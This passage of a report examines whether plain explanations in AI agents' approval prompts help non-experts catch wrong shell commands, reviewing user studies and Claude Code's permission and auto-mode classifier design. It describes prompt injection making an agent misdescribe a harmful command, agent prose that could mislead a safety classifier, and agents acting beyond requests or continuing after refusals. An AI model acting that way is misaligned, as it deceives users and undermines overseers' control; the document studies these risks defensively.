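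Non-experts have more to gain than most participants in those studies. Bansal and colleagues' participants judged more than 80% of reviews correctly without help, and Zhu and colleagues' students did about as well on mathematics. Neither group needed an explanation to understand the question. A non-expert who sees only the text of A, B and C has little information to judge them by. Zhu and colleagues also tested language models that judged only 55% of the answers correctly on their own, and the justifications raised this to 85%. People who start with similarly low accuracy might also benefit if the description is faithful.

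The type of explanation matters too. Bansal and colleagues showed people arguments or evidence for an answer, and Irons and colleagues used a model instructed to justify the answer. A back-translation written without the request contains no argument for the command. If the command is wrong, a faithful description gives the reader evidence of that, so the persuasion account should apply less. It still applies to appearance, since a fluent paragraph beside a command may reassure people who do not read it closely.

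The shell is also a harder case because mistakes are rarer. In these studies, the AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews, 20% of the mazes, 30% of the animal details and half of the assertions. Current models get well over 90% of clearly worded one-line requests right, so a user may read dozens of descriptions that match their requests before one that does not. People probably read less carefully after a long run of good commands, so they would approve wrong commands more often than these studies suggest.

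The participants also had nothing else to do, whereas people at work take shortcuts. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, interviewed 14 scientists who use AI to write code. Their most common check was to run the code and look at the output, which is too late for a command that deletes files. Some accepted the model's own explanation without checking any other source. Most were confident that they would catch errors, but records of their work showed that the AI had introduced several changes in the code's behaviour that could have affected their science.

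An exact description would probably help non-experts reject commands like C, where they would read that everything will be removed. It would help less with commands like B, where they have to notice a phrase and care about it. A description that leaves out the subfolders would probably not help and might raise confidence in the wrong command. The evidence for these guesses comes from people doing other tasks, and the guess about commands like B could easily be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

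An experiment could settle the matter at a modest cost. Four groups of non-experts would judge a mixture of right and wrong commands, with each group given either no explanation, an exact description, a description with an omission, or a list of affected files. The researchers would record approvals, confidence and time. The main difficulty is that wrong commands must be rare for the test to be realistic. Each group would need to judge about 90 wrong commands to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in the share approved. If each person saw 20 commands and two were wrong, that would take at least 45 people per group, or 180 in all. Irons and colleagues recruited nearly that many, for sessions that lasted 17 minutes on average.

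## Explanations in the approval prompts of AI agents

An AI agent may run dozens of shell commands during a single task, some without asking and others only after the user approves them. Users would therefore read most explanations of commands in approval prompts, often while doing other work.

### What a prompt displays

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a well-documented example. In its Manual mode, Anthropic explains, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It skips the prompt for commands it recognises as read-only, such as `ls`, which lists files, and ordinary `find` searches. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains:

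- a short description, "Run the test suite"
- the command itself, `npm test`
- a note that the command requires approval
- four options: approve it, approve it and stop asking about similar commands, approve it and switch to automatic review, or refuse it

Commands A, B and C would all trigger a prompt in Manual mode. Users can tell Claude Code to stop asking about `find`, but it still asks about searches that delete files. It also asks about `find` commands with an unquoted wildcard, because the shell could replace the wildcard with a file name that `find` treats as a flag, such as `-delete`.

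On some Claude Code prompts, pressing Ctrl+E shows an explanation of the command and its risk without running it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes this feature and suggests five questions to ask before approving a command, including exactly which files it touches and whether the user can reverse it. Programmers can often answer these questions by reading the command, but non-experts need the explanation to include the answers.

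Showing an explanation only on request saves time for users who don't need one. But users have to suspect a problem before they press the keys to request it, and a reassuring short description makes that suspicion less likely.

### When an agent describes its own command

The agent writes the short description itself. To run a command, Claude fills in one field with the command and another with a description. In an example from Anthropic's guide for developers, the command `ls` comes with the description "Lists files and directories".

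An agent's explanation of its own command is not quite a back-translation, because the agent knows the request and may describe what it meant the command to do. For command C, it would probably write "Delete old log files". Even a correct explanation may give only the command's purpose. For example, "Run the test suite" is a fair summary of `npm test`, but that command runs whatever the project's settings define as its test.

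The description can also be deliberately misleading. Web pages and files sometimes contain hidden instructions that take over an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The attacker could then make the agent describe a harmful command as harmless.

Anthropic guards against this problem when a model reviews the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, decides whether an action can go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's descriptions or other prose. Otherwise the agent's prose might lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. When the developers also gave it the agent's messages and tool outputs, the classifier did worse on a set of actions that had gone beyond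 what users wanted.

People in Manual mode see the agent's description. Programmers can ignore it and read the command, but it may be the only part of the prompt that non-experts understand, so removing it would not help them. Non-experts need a back-translation written without access to the request, both in the prompt and in on-demand explanations.

The agent's own description could still be useful beside the independent one. For command C, the prompt might read: "The agent wants to delete old log files. This command deletes everything in this folder." The contradiction would be obvious even to someone who had forgotten the exact wording of their request.

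### How people respond to prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. It warns of "approval fatigue", where people who see many prompts stop paying close attention. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the approval rate at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Suppose 3 of every 100 commands are wrong. A user who catches all three approves 97%, but so does a user who rejects three commands at random. Anthropic says users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they do object to some proposals. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users may reject one just to ask for changes.

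Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. The testers were in a coding study and did not know that it was measuring their approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

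The participants were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Real users might well do better, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the classifier. The experiment did not compare different explanations, so a better approval prompt might have helped. The result also supports a product change that Anthropic was announcing.

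Interviews give some idea of how people read prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

| How they handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
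| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. These answers are self-reported, and the testers' results suggest that some people may overstate how careful they are. The amount of skimming is one more reason to mention a deletion in the first few words of an explanation.

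Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its approval prompts carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which could increase both the number of incidents they hear of and the number of actions they approve.

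Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though careful people may also be more likely to read diffs. A list of the files a command will delete would give non-experts something similarly concrete.

After a user refuses a command, the agent may try to reach the same goal in a different way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Claude Code lets users attach a comment when they refuse a command, and the agent treats the comment as the reason for the refusal. A user who has read that command B searches "all its subfolders" can write "leave the subfolders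 alone", which rules out more than command B.

### Four versions of the same prompt

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more informative prompts lead to better decisions. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only" from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, but sending the file would break the user's rule.

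The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half about harmless actions and half about actions that broke a rule.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, plus the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
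| The same, plus the user's original rule and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's consequence linked to the steps behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, the prompt for `report.csv` showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The prompt did not label this a violation, so users still had to check the action against their rule.

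Between the first and last versions, wrong approvals fell by more than half, but the median decision took twice as long and people approved slightly fewer harmless actions. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, which the last step only reorganised. After adjustment, that step reduced wrong approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the step may have had no effect on them. People decided about five seconds faster than with the log.

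The third version added both the user's rule and the log, so the experiment can't show how much each helped. This matters for shell commands because repeating the request in a prompt takes one line, while a log can take pages. If the request ("in this folder") appears directly above the explanation of the command ("and all its subfolders"), the user can compare them without having to remember what they typed.

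The tasks involved email and calendars, online documents and purchasing, not shell commands, but similar problems occur in the shell. An agent might write a script early in a session and ask to run it much later with the description "Run the cleanup script". A useful explanation would include what the script deletes, which appears only in the earlier step. Long chains may need more than one sentence of explanation. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions whether they saw the log or the linked consequence.

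The statements in the experiment were always correct. The researchers' monitoring program works out such consequences from a record of the agent's actions. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing users these gaps in the evidence, because users might otherwise assume that an action is safe when no warning appears.

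### Deciding in advance

People who tire of prompts could instead set rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

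One group approved or refused each action individually. In a second group, a model let some actions through and prompted for approval of the rest. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. All the prompts described the action in plain language.

The group that decided on every action case by case blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 53.9% for the group with automated review and 39.6% for the group with rules. The adjusted gap between rules and case-by-case approval was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rules and automated review was less certain and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

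The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions to prompts. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand. Some approved actions that, before the simulation, they had said the assistant should never take. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once setup was included.

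Fewer prompts therefore do not automatically lead to more careful decisions. Yan could not determine why the group with rules approved more. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel they had already taken a precaution. The comparison is imperfect, because people in this group saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask".

Case-by-case approval gave more encouraging results. Participants in that group allowed 94.1% of the required actions but only 40.3% of the unrequested ones, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Non-experts can evidently tell many of these actions apart when the wording is clear. Some approvals of unrequested actions may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have considered helpful. But no real money or files were at stake. Every group also had plain descriptions, so the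 study does not show how much the descriptions helped.

Rules for shell commands are an extra difficulty because the user has to know what each command can do. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks `rm` would not stop command C, which deletes files with `find`. A broader rule against deleting anything would stop C, but it would also stop command A, which does what the user asked.

### When an explanation is worth its reading time

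Reading an explanation takes time whenever one appears, but it prevents harm only when the command is wrong. It is worth reading if

w × d × L > t + (1 − w) × r × F

where

- w is the share of commands that are wrong
- d is the reduction in the share of wrong commands approved
- L is the time it takes to repair the damage from a wrong command
- t is the extra reading time
- r is the increase in the share of right commands refused
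- F is the time lost to each such refusal

For a rough idea of the numbers, compare the short description with the linked consequences in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Wrong approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points, refusals of harmless actions rose by 5.8 points, and the median decision took 16.9 seconds longer. If a mistaken refusal costs one minute, the explanation pays off when the damage from a wrong command would take longer than this to repair:

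| Share of commands that are wrong | Repair time above which the explanation pays off |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 hours |

Command C would easily pass the test in a folder of family photos with no backup, even if only one command in 1,000 were wrong. A command that creates an empty folder would almost never pass. The table is based on the assumptions that the results carry over to shell commands and that people read the hundredth explanation as carefully as the first. But each unnecessary explanation probably makes people less likely to read the next one, which is another reason to be selective.

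Salerno and colleagues suggest telling users in the prompt whether and how they can undo an action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. For command A in the small example folder, the prompt could read "Permanently deletes 1 file, `app.log`. You can recover it only from a backup." The agent could also move the file to the trash instead of deleting it. The user could then easily repair a mistake and would need less explanation beforehand. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

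A tool that explains only risky commands must first recognise them. `find` with `-delete` is easy to spot, but `python3 setup.py` can look routine while running a harmful program. Whether a command is reversible also depends on the current state of the machine. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to their last saved version, which is harmless if nothing has changed since but otherwise destroys unsaved work. Claude Code's classifier now receives the project's current state before it assesses such commands, and an approval prompt could use the same information. When a tool can't determine what a command will do, it should treat the command as risky. Claude Code does something similar in Manual mode by asking about any command it can't fully analyse.

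Automatic review is already replacing many prompts. Auto mode became the default mode for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026 and later for all plans, with some exceptions. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the difference was in the same direction as in the experiment with paid testers.

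The classifier makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the developers examined, it had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

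Users are better placed to answer that question, as long as they understand what the agent is about to do. A prompt for command B could read: "You asked to delete old logs in this folder. This command also deletes them from all its subfolders. Do you want that?" The user can answer without knowing Bash and has to read only the part that goes beyond the request.
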